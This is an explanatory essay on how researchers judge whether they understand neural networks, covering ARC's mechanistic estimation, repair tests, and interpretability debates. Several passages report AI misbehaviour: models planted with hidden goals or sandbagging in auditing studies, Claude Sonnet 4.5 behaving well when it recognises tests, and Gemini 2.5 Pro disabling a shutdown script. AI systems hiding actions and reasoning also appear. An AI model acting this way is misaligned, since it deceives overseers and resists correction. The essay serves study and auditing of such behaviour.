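Without this knowledge, she would have to run the model about 10¹⁸ times before she could expect to see one catastrophe. With it, she can estimate how often each of the three conditions holds from about a million runs each, or three million in total. If she also understood why each condition holds when it does, she might need even fewer.

Her estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they had a common cause and always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than her estimate. A few million runs would reveal a mistake of that size. But if the true probability were 10⁻¹⁵, her estimate would be too low by a factor of a thousand, and no feasible number of runs would reveal the error. Unlike a proof, a mechanistic estimate based on a false explanation can make a model look much safer than it is.

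### Measuring surprise

ARC needs some way to tell a good explanation from a poor one without the discipline of proof. One of its two methods is surprise accounting, which measures how surprising a network's behaviour remains once someone has explained it. The unit is the bit. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries one bit and two heads in a row carry two. The total has two parts:

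total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first part counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on. Without it, a researcher could remove all the surprise by listing everything the network does.

ARC illustrates this with a logic circuit that takes eight true-or-false inputs and returns "true" for all 256 combinations. The circuit has two halves, and a final OR gate returns "true" if either half does.

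| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half has an OR in the same place in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate gives "true" for three of its four possible inputs, so noticing the gate removes more than half the surprise and adds one bit to the explanation. The pattern of NOT gates seems hardly worth mentioning by itself, but together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other. One of the halves must therefore output "true", so no surprise remains.

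The method also scores lookup tables fairly, including ones like the table for the bracket classifier. A short rule has a lower total than a table if the network follows the rule. But if the network has only memorised a list of unrelated facts, the list itself may have the lowest total, in which case it is a good enough explanation.

Training selects a network from a vast number of possible ones, and this selection can also be measured in bits. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for instance, applies ten bits of optimisation, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. By ARC's definition, someone fully understands why a network performs well if the total surprise of her mechanistic estimate is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. The selection then accounts for all the coincidences, and there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

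### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights on which people can try to meet this standard. ARC has worked longest on a family of networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest network ARC describes has ten weights and takes two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, so it only has to find the smaller. It uses the sign of *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions, the larger coefficient favors the correct answer. In the other two, the network is right when *x*₀ and *x*₁ are close only if the coefficients are nearly equal, and they are, to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only in a thin wedge of inputs where *x*₀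 and *x*₁ are almost the same. ARC used the width of the wedge to calculate an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate it measured.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten weights and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1 in size added 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in four regions added 4, and the two near-equalities added 11 each. ARC considers this full understanding because training probably had to apply about as much optimisation to make the coefficients so nearly equal. ARC didn't measure that optimisation, so even in this tiny network it relied on judgement to decide that the surprise and the optimisation match.

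ARC's next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than about the previous one. It could no longer examine the regions one by one and had to use approximate symmetries in the weights.

The third network has 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Two others find the largest number so far, excluding one earlier number, and then subtract the latest. Leaving out one number at a time helps because the largest number is the only one whose removal lowers the maximum. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, though it uses 22 neurons. But most of the other 11 neurons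 in the trained network have dense connections that are hard to describe this way, and the approximations get worse as the neurons get more complicated. ARC could not use what it knew to make an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy, so by its own standard it does not understand the network.

### Competing with random sampling

In practice, ARC relies more on its other method, which compares a mechanistic estimate with one obtained by running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computation. Random sampling is a demanding baseline. If a network is right half the time, the accuracy measured on *N* random inputs has an expected squared error of 0.25/*N*. With 10,000 inputs, the measurement is typically off by about half a percentage point, regardless of the network's size or how it works.

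ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every network design there is a procedure that estimates average outputs mechanistically and is at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. The procedure receives the weights and an explanation of the particular network. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, and ARC doesn't require that a person could read it.

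The reasoning behind the conjecture is that something about a circuit must produce its average output. Suppose a circuit with 100 true-or-false inputs looks as though it should answer "true" half the time, but does so 49 per cent of the time. Perhaps two parts of it use the same inputs and so tend to agree, which the explanation can include. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and the answer happens to be "true" for 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for that figure, but if the explanation identifies the ten inputs, an estimator can check every combination.

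Someone could satisfy the conjecture as stated by writing the answer into the explanation. ARC prevents this by requiring the estimator to answer a randomly chosen question from a large family of questions about the network. An explanation of limited length can't list all the answers, so it has to describe something that helps answer many of the questions.

The estimator in the conjecture also has to be "mechanistic", since otherwise it could just sample. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the rule for mechanistic estimation as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. In ARC's example, an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but an estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Random sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator must count those 100 outputs as 1 and keep assuming an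 average of 0 for all the other inputs, until somebody finds a reason in the network's structure for the ones.

This makes sense for a model that might behave well whenever it appears to be under test, because the observed cases would then be unrepresentative, but it would be a foolish way to test an ordinary machine. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", so that part of an otherwise exact standard remains unclear.

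### Results on networks that have learned nothing

ARC has made the most progress with networks whose weights are still random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports a method for estimating the average output of an MLP, a plain neural network with no attention, without running it. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates a statistical summary of the activations layer by layer.

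For example, if the sum a neuron receives follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative sums with zero, its average activation is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average from 10,000 random inputs would give a typical error of about 0.006, whereas the calculation is exact and needs no samples. In a whole network, the sums don't follow a perfect bell curve and the neurons influence each other, so the method has to track more than means and standard deviations.

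For a fixed number of layers, the computation needed grows more slowly with the network's width for the method than for sampling, so the method needs less if the layers are wide enough. With four layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. Sampling with *N* inputs gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in *N*, but with the same amount of computation the method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times lower than that to within 30 per cent.

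The method gets worse as networks get deeper. In June 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on it. Entrants' programs received the weights of a random network and had to estimate the average activation of each neuron in its last layer within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best possible methods to be mechanistic.

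The first competitive phase, which used networks 32 layers deep, went against the expectation. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the simplest form of layer-by-layer calculation had a squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling, because small errors in the means accumulated over all 32 layers. Calculation still helped one team, which used calculated averages from the sixth layer to correct its samples and cut their squared error by a factor of 2.4. The survey doesn't cover the leaders' methods, since they published nothing.

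For the second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give mechanistic methods a better chance. If such methods won that phase, the result for narrow, deep networks would still stand. A high score does not by itself establish understanding, and the contest's rules reflect this. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC sets aside a separate prize for the method that most improves understanding, and expresses less interest in entries that depend heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code.

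An outsider can also do better than plain random sampling by using importance sampling, which means choosing inputs likely to trigger a rare event and then correcting the estimate for that choice. *Low probability estimation* reports that when Hilton's team estimated the probabilities of rare outputs from language models with one to four layers, methods that used the internals were more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than sophisticated forms of importance sampling. A researcher who claims that her understanding helped should therefore also compare her estimate with the best outside method.

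### A stronger conjecture fails

ARC had hoped to replace the vague word "mechanistic" with a criterion a computer could check. The squared error of random sampling falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of runs, and the sum of these errors over all n is infinite. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator whose errors have a finite sum, which would make it slightly but definitely better than sampling. Researchers, or AI systems working for them, could then have searched for estimators with a finite sum and hoped to find mechanistic ones.

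*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports a counterexample to the conjecture. An internal OpenAI model found it after ARC had worked on the topic for about six months, and ARC verified it with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample disproves one version of the conjecture outright. The main version is very likely false too, though disproving it may require a standard kind of assumption about which problems are hard to compute.

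The result doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimator to match sampling. It also doesn't affect the estimators ARC had already found for particular problems, such as the share of solutions to a random logical formula, which do achieve a finite total. Hilton and colleagues regard the result as only a small setback for the principle, but it is a larger one for anyone who wants to use the principle as a test. Some refinements of sampling also achieve a finite total without being mechanistic, so a finite total would not have proved understanding even if the conjecture had been true. For now, someone has to judge whether an estimate follows from a network's structure.

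### What a good estimate leaves unexplained

ARC's standard can exclude useful knowledge. ARC's researchers can say what five neurons in the 432-weight network compute, and anybody could test this by changing one of those neurons and checking the predicted effect on the others. The researchers don't understand why the network is right 95.3 per cent of the time, but that is a separate question. Requiring a proof can also exclude useful knowledge, and the coset explanation of the card networks may be an example. A failed calculation shows that an explanation is incomplete or that nobody has found a good way to calculate with it, but it doesn't show that the explanation is wrong.

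One can also estimate an average well while knowing little about the individual cases. A tenth of π's digits are probably zeros, but knowing this doesn't help anyone find the thousandth digit. The estimates for random networks are an extreme case, because these networks have learned no algorithm that anyone could discover. ARC regards these estimates as a starting point for following a network through training. Until it can do that, its success with random networks shows that calculation can replace sampling, but not that anyone can explain what a trained network has learned.

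A network can meet a guarantee of average accuracy even if it fails on the inputs that matter to a user. In Gross and colleagues' networks, the copying step is unreliable for numbers below about seven. Only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers, so a network could get all of those inputs wrong and still meet a guarantee of 95 per cent. The guarantee would be worthless to a user who mostly compared small numbers.

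An engineer can reduce this problem by choosing which inputs to average over based on the decision she has to make. For a bracket classifier, she could calculate accuracy only on strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in which a closing bracket comes too early, rather than on all strings. But she can't narrow the set indefinitely, because if it contains only `())(`, the calculation amounts to running the network on that string, which anyone can do without understanding the network.

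## Repairing, rebuilding and finding what was hidden

Ylikoski counts repairing a device, or building a new one, among the ways to show that one understands it. These tests are attractive because people outside the field can judge the result. If an engineer says she has repaired a bracket classifier that accepted `())(`, anyone can type in the string and check whether the classifier now rejects it.

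### The radio and the microprocessor

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagined his fellow biologists trying to repair a transistor radio with the methods they use on cells. He chose a radio because engineers already know how radios work, which makes it easy to judge how well the methods work.

In his story, the biologists buy many identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see when the music stops. They discover that the radio needs a long extendable object, which they name the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then finds that some radios play without it but need a graphite object instead. Both objects are aerials, as an engineer would presumably have recognised, but the biologists argue until somebody finds a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs.

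This knowledge lets the biologists repair a radio with a burnt-out part, because the part looks different from its counterpart in a working radio. They can't repair a radio whose parts are out of tune, because bad tuning doesn't change how the parts look or connect. Lazebnik thinks an engineer could repair it, because her circuit diagram gives the value of each component and lets her calculate what the radio should do. He adds that his own radio stayed broken partly because he no longer had its diagram.

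A neural network can be out of tune in the same way. Suppose the third of the neurons that detect early closing brackets in the hand-made nesting network wrongly subtracts 1 before it replaces negative results with zero. It now stays at zero when the balance drops to −1, so the network accepts `())(`. An engineer who ablates the neurons one at a time will find that removing this one changes no answers, because it is active only on strings that start with three closing brackets, which the first neuron already rejects. She might well conclude that the third neuron is useless, when it is the broken part. To repair it, she has to know what number it should compute.

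In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, while it started up three video games. They knew how all 3,510 transistors were connected and could record or disable any of them. Engineers already understood the chip at every level, so Jonas and Kording could check each finding against how the chip actually works.

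| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Disable each transistor in turn | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some stopped only one | Transistors do simple jobs such as addition, and none is specific to a game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors tracked brightness closely | The ones examined have no direct connection with brightness |
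| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms resembling those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past activity | Some real influences between regions | The method also missed a real influence in one game |
| Reduce all the activity to a few patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

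Several of these findings were true but did not help explain how the chip works. None of the methods revealed what an engineering student learns, that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. Jonas and Kording admit that brains differ from chips in many ways. They also think they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation instead of starting a whole game. But they see little reason to expect methods that fail on a simple processor to succeed on a brain.

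Another proposed standard, besides repair, is that a person understands a part of a system when she can describe its inputs, outputs and the steps between them so accurately that a synthetic part could replace it.

### Writing the weights by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tried something close to this on InceptionV1, an image classifier, in *Curve Circuits* (2021). Some of its neurons respond to curves at a particular angle. They worked out from the weights how the network builds these curve detectors from simpler detectors for lines and edges, then used the main ideas to write a new network by hand. When they showed artificial curves to both networks, the hand-written neurons responded roughly as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and angles.

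Ablation shows less about a circuit than rebuilding it by hand does. If a curve detector stops responding when a researcher removes the line detectors, she learns that it needs them and perhaps nothing else. To write the weights herself, she has to decide how strongly each line detector should excite or suppress the curve detector. The description "curve detectors combine lines" is true but too vague to tell her that. If her account leaves out something essential, the copy won't work.

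A working copy shows that her account is sufficient to produce the behaviour. The trained network may still produce it some other way, and a person can write a bracket classifier without ever having seen a trained one. ARC later built a network by hand to find the second-largest of ten numbers. It took the central idea from a trained network, but the copy was larger and more accurate. ARC clearly understood an algorithm well enough to build with it. But the copy didn't reproduce the trained network's mistakes, and ARC doesn't consider the trained network understood.

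A copy is therefore better evidence if it also fails where the original does, on inputs the builder didn't use. A stricter test would be to replace the original part of the trained network with the hand-written one and check that everything else works as before. This would also reveal any other function the original part had.

Researchers can also use what they learn from one model to design a better one. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists several examples. The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to trace what influences an image classifier's answers, and used it to find a classifier that was among the best of its time. These successes show that the analysis was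 useful, but they are weaker evidence for any particular explanation, because designers try many changes and keep the ones that work.

### Searching for a flaw that somebody planted

When a real model misbehaves, nobody has a list of the true causes to check an explanation against. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a hidden goal or flaw and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and others did this with a hidden goal in 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, see this as a test of what interpretability exists to do, which is to understand what is going on inside a model.

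Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the search harder by including models that had not been made to sandbag. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one can. One team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests, and the other three did not but had distracting habits that could be mistaken for sandbagging. A second team of the same size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To win outright, it had to be at least 90 per cent confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and at most 50 per cent confident that each of the others was. It also had to support its findings of sandbagging with evidence that a referee could follow.

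The second team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, prompt the models and apply probes that look for signs of deception in the activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three normal models as sandbaggers. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also gave false positives, and the team found it hard to know when to trust them. The team then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than the average result from tossing a coin.

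After the game, the two teams worked together and tried other methods. Sparse autoencoders and improved probes looked promising, but Taylor and colleagues warn that success at this stage is not strong evidence that the investigating team could have won without knowing the answers. The same caution applies to a researcher who finds the "cause" of a fault after being told what the fault is. Taylor and colleagues also could not estimate how often such investigations fail, because they had too few models and only one investigating team.

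The game showed that repair can be easier than diagnosis. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagger's full performance, so someone could repair them all without knowing which models they were. But this training sometimes raised the scores of innocent models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

### Auditing with and without the internals

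In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran planted-flaw tests on a much larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to disclose it. The investigator was an AI agent that could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any described the hidden behaviour. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

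| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Uses the internals? | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes many texts for the model to continue | no | 58.0% |
| A helper that gets the model to write many users' messages | no | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes many openings for the model's replies | no | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a second language model to write a wide variety of prompts. When the agent used the same techniques but wrote the prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

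Tools that read or changed a model's internals helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent with the tools. The tools made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model.

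A tool can score poorly even when it reveals something useful. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some tools produced good evidence about the hidden behaviour, but the agent used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise or didn't turn it into the right hypothesis. A more skilled investigator might have done better with the same tools.

High scores need similar care. Somebody who had never seen the model might include flattery among ten guesses. The comparison with ordinary chat allows for this, since both investigators get ten guesses. Success also depends on how the developers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of attempts on models trained on documents, but it helped only modestly on those trained on conversations, and almost not at all if they had also had the stronger training against confessing.

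*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that the more often a model with a planted bias put that bias into words, the more often an auditing agent found it by ordinary questioning, with a correlation of 0.79. An auditor who succeeds on models that often state their bias has therefore shown less than one who succeeds on models that rarely do. The paper also recommends combining tools that read a model's internals with ordinary questioning when testing them, because anyone with access to a model's activations can almost certainly talk to it as well. Such an auditor needs to show that reading the activations revealed something that questioning did not.

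### The laboratories' change of priorities

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that their interpretability team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In their new approach, which they call pragmatic, a researcher starts from a goal that would help make future AI safe, chooses a "proxy task" that gives objective feedback on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first.

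One of their reasons is that a nearly complete understanding still seems far out of reach, while AI is advancing quickly. Another is that they found it easy to fool themselves. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured their progress by how accurately a few features could reproduce a model's activations. They got better at this without knowing how useful any given improvement was. They learned more when they predicted that classifiers built from these features would work better on unfamiliar inputs and found that this was mostly false.

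Their main example of success involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour in it, because it often recognised that it was being tested and behaved accordingly. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method. The result supports the team's account only if changing the activations in an unrelated direction doesn't have the same effect.

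Another of their examples didn't involve looking inside the model. Researchers told Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would be shut down before it had finished a set of maths problems. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after they had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When the researchers reworded the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This is good evidence that they understood why the model resisted, in terms of its instructions. The experiment didn't show which parts of the network were responsible, but the researchers didn't need to know that for their purpose.

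In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December. His team had mainly tried to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey explains that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators need to find out why.

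He also worries that researchers will learn less and less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Questioning a model may work best today but fail on a model that reveals less, and the Gemini investigation would have been much harder if the model hadn't written down its confusion. This is a fair reason to keep developing tools for studying the internals despite AuditBench, but a team that uses them to explain a real incident still has to show that they work. Since nobody knows the true cause of the incident for certain, the team's record on planted flaws matters a great deal.

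Potts, who is optimistic about interpretability, wrote in August 2025 that he still couldn't point to a success story in safety. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely flattering. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit that caused the flattery. Potts wrote this before Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5, which is a better candidate for a success story, although it improved a safety test and did not make the model itself safer.

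### Success without understanding, and understanding without success

Critics worry that researchers who are rewarded for results will stop trying to understand models. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when the field tries to measure both understanding and success at changing models, the second crowds out the first. It cites tools that describe a model's activations in words. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the descriptions may include thoughts the model never had. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the pragmatic approach but warns that the harder people work on a proxy task, the further it may drift from the goal it stands for. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a test set and still miss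 every serious deception.

Trial and error can also produce a repair that looks like the result of insight. Someone with no theory could steer a faulty model against thousands of features in turn and keep the one that most improved its accuracy. The same repair is much stronger evidence of understanding if the researcher picked the feature because of what she thought it did, before she knew its effect on accuracy.

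Understanding may also come long before anyone has a use for it. Potts points out that number theory seemed useless until modern encryption. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post asks the reader to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had come up with those theories. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, practical steps. Nanda and colleagues think the first commenter might be right, and want part of the field to keep doing open-ended research. But they expect too many researchers to choose it, because it is the work researchers enjoy most.

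This disagreement is mostly about how researchers should spend their time, and has less bearing on what counts as evidence. A discovery with no practical use can still support a risky prediction, and Nanda and colleagues accept such predictions as proxy tasks. For example, ARC can test its claims about single neurons in a network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, though nobody needs such a network. The lack of a practical result therefore counts against a claim of understanding only if the claim implied that the speaker could produce one.

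### When a practical success counts

Suppose an engineer repairs the mistuned bracket network by removing the stray subtraction. A colleague who has never looked inside the network repairs another copy by training it on a few hundred extra strings until it rejects `())(`. The code editor's users have no reason to prefer one repair to the other, but the engineer wants hers to count as evidence that she understands the network.

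The repair supports her explanation only if she needed the explanation to make it. If she changed numbers at random until the network rejected `())(`, she did what her colleague did, but less efficiently. She can show that she needed the explanation by writing down beforehand which number is wrong, what it should be, and how else the network's answers will change. Here she would write that the network will start rejecting strings whose balance drops below zero at the third bracket and nowhere else, and that no other answer will change.

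A researcher also has to choose the task before seeing the results. Someone who tries to fix twenty faults and reports only the two that went away may have succeeded by chance. Blind auditing tests prevent this because another person sets the problem and knows the answer.

Finally, she has to do better than people who use simpler methods with the same amount of time. If her colleague's extra training works equally well on new strings and does no more damage elsewhere, the repair alone is no evidence for her account, because he got the same result without it. Her account may still be right, and her written prediction about exactly which answers would change is still good evidence for it. But if his version now rejects `())(` and also some properly nested strings, while hers makes no mistakes, her understanding has produced a better repair than his training did.

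## How much of the model has been understood

An engineer who repairs one neuron has shown that she understands that neuron, but a network may have thousands of others. If she says she understands "most of" the network, she has to say whether she means most of its neurons, connections, behaviours or inputs. In October 2026 researchers argued in public about how much of today's language models anyone understands. One side put it at roughly 90 per cent and the other at less than 0.01 per cent, partly because they were counting different things.

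### What the two sides counted

The argument began on 15 October with an essay by Nick Cammarata, who had helped to rewrite an image classifier's curve detectors by hand and now works at the AI company Goodfire. Some neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores unrelated ones together. If so, researchers can learn almost nothing from which concepts share a neuron, and must first untangle the network with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder.

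Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons are legible as they are. He counts "poles", the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

On 19 October, MIT Technology Review reported reactions to the essay. According to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it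 changed the overall picture much. He also thought it used the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and said that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

There is no obvious unit for measuring how much of a model's "inner workings", in Hilton's phrase, someone has understood, but ARC requires much more than being able to say what a neuron does. Its researchers can describe 31 per cent of the neurons in their network with 432 weights, yet the largest trained network they think they more or less fully understand has only 32 weights.

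Both figures could be right about the same model. Suppose someone has correctly labelled 90 per cent of its neurons, and the unlabelled ones are scattered at random. If a behaviour depends on ten neurons, the chance that all ten have labels is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. If it depends on a hundred, the chance is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent. Someone who counts neurons can therefore report 90 per cent while someone who counts fully labelled behaviours reports almost nothing, though Hilton may not have had this explanation in mind. Even a full set of labels might not explain how the neurons work together.

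### Being puzzled by a neuron

The feeling of not understanding can mislead people too. A famous neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers saw no connection between the two and took the neuron as evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape shared by both. If he is right, the neuron detected a single feature that the researchers had failed to recognise.

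Researchers were puzzled partly because of their own limits and those of their tools. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 a rater scored neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, Cammarata's own project at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now reports that one of Qwen's neurons, which responds to the *Titanic*, seemed to respond to several other unrelated things because the tool showed only the preceding text. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next.

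Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These might seem unrelated to someone who saw only the finished neuron, but watching it during training would show how each developed from the last.

The rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent doesn't measure how much researchers have learned, because the models, the tools and the definition of "one job" all changed. Cammarata regards his figure as a rough guide and says it depends on how many weak activations he includes and on whether, for example, similar idioms in two languages count as one thing.

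People can also find connections too easily. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in random combinations of neurons about as often as in single neurons, and someone determined to connect cats with cars could probably find several ways. The V-shape explanation needs the same tests as any other. It predicts that the neuron will respond to a V in a picture with no cat or car, and less to a cat if something hides the V.

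Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with a more modern design. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer are now easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He calls it "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand". That describes his own sense of understanding, and other people can't check "mostly" until he says what he is counting.

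### Several percentages for one model

Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire published more detailed evidence in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups, or experts, and uses only a few groups for each token. When they silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

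They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways. Another model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. When a neuron was removed, activations simulated from its description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage, for the range in which the neuron is strongly active. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

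The last two results are more impressive. Random text is an easy comparison because it seldom contains the near misses that would expose a wrong description. Writing text that activates a neuron more strongly than any previous text is harder to do by luck. But the results are best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

The 92.2 per cent means that the model can work with 7.8 per cent of the neurons in the chosen experts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), shows how much this share depends on which neurons are counted. The model also has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting its neurons too, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces this to 12 per cent, within the same rise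 in loss.

The reply also measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. The table gives the results for the four model families without separate experts.

| Family | Smallest and largest model, in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
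| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In each of these families, the share of neurons needed falls as the models grow. In Gemma 3, it falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. Larger models are cleaner when measured by share, but when measured by the number of neurons needed, there is twenty times as much to explain. The number matters more for tracing how a model produced one answer.

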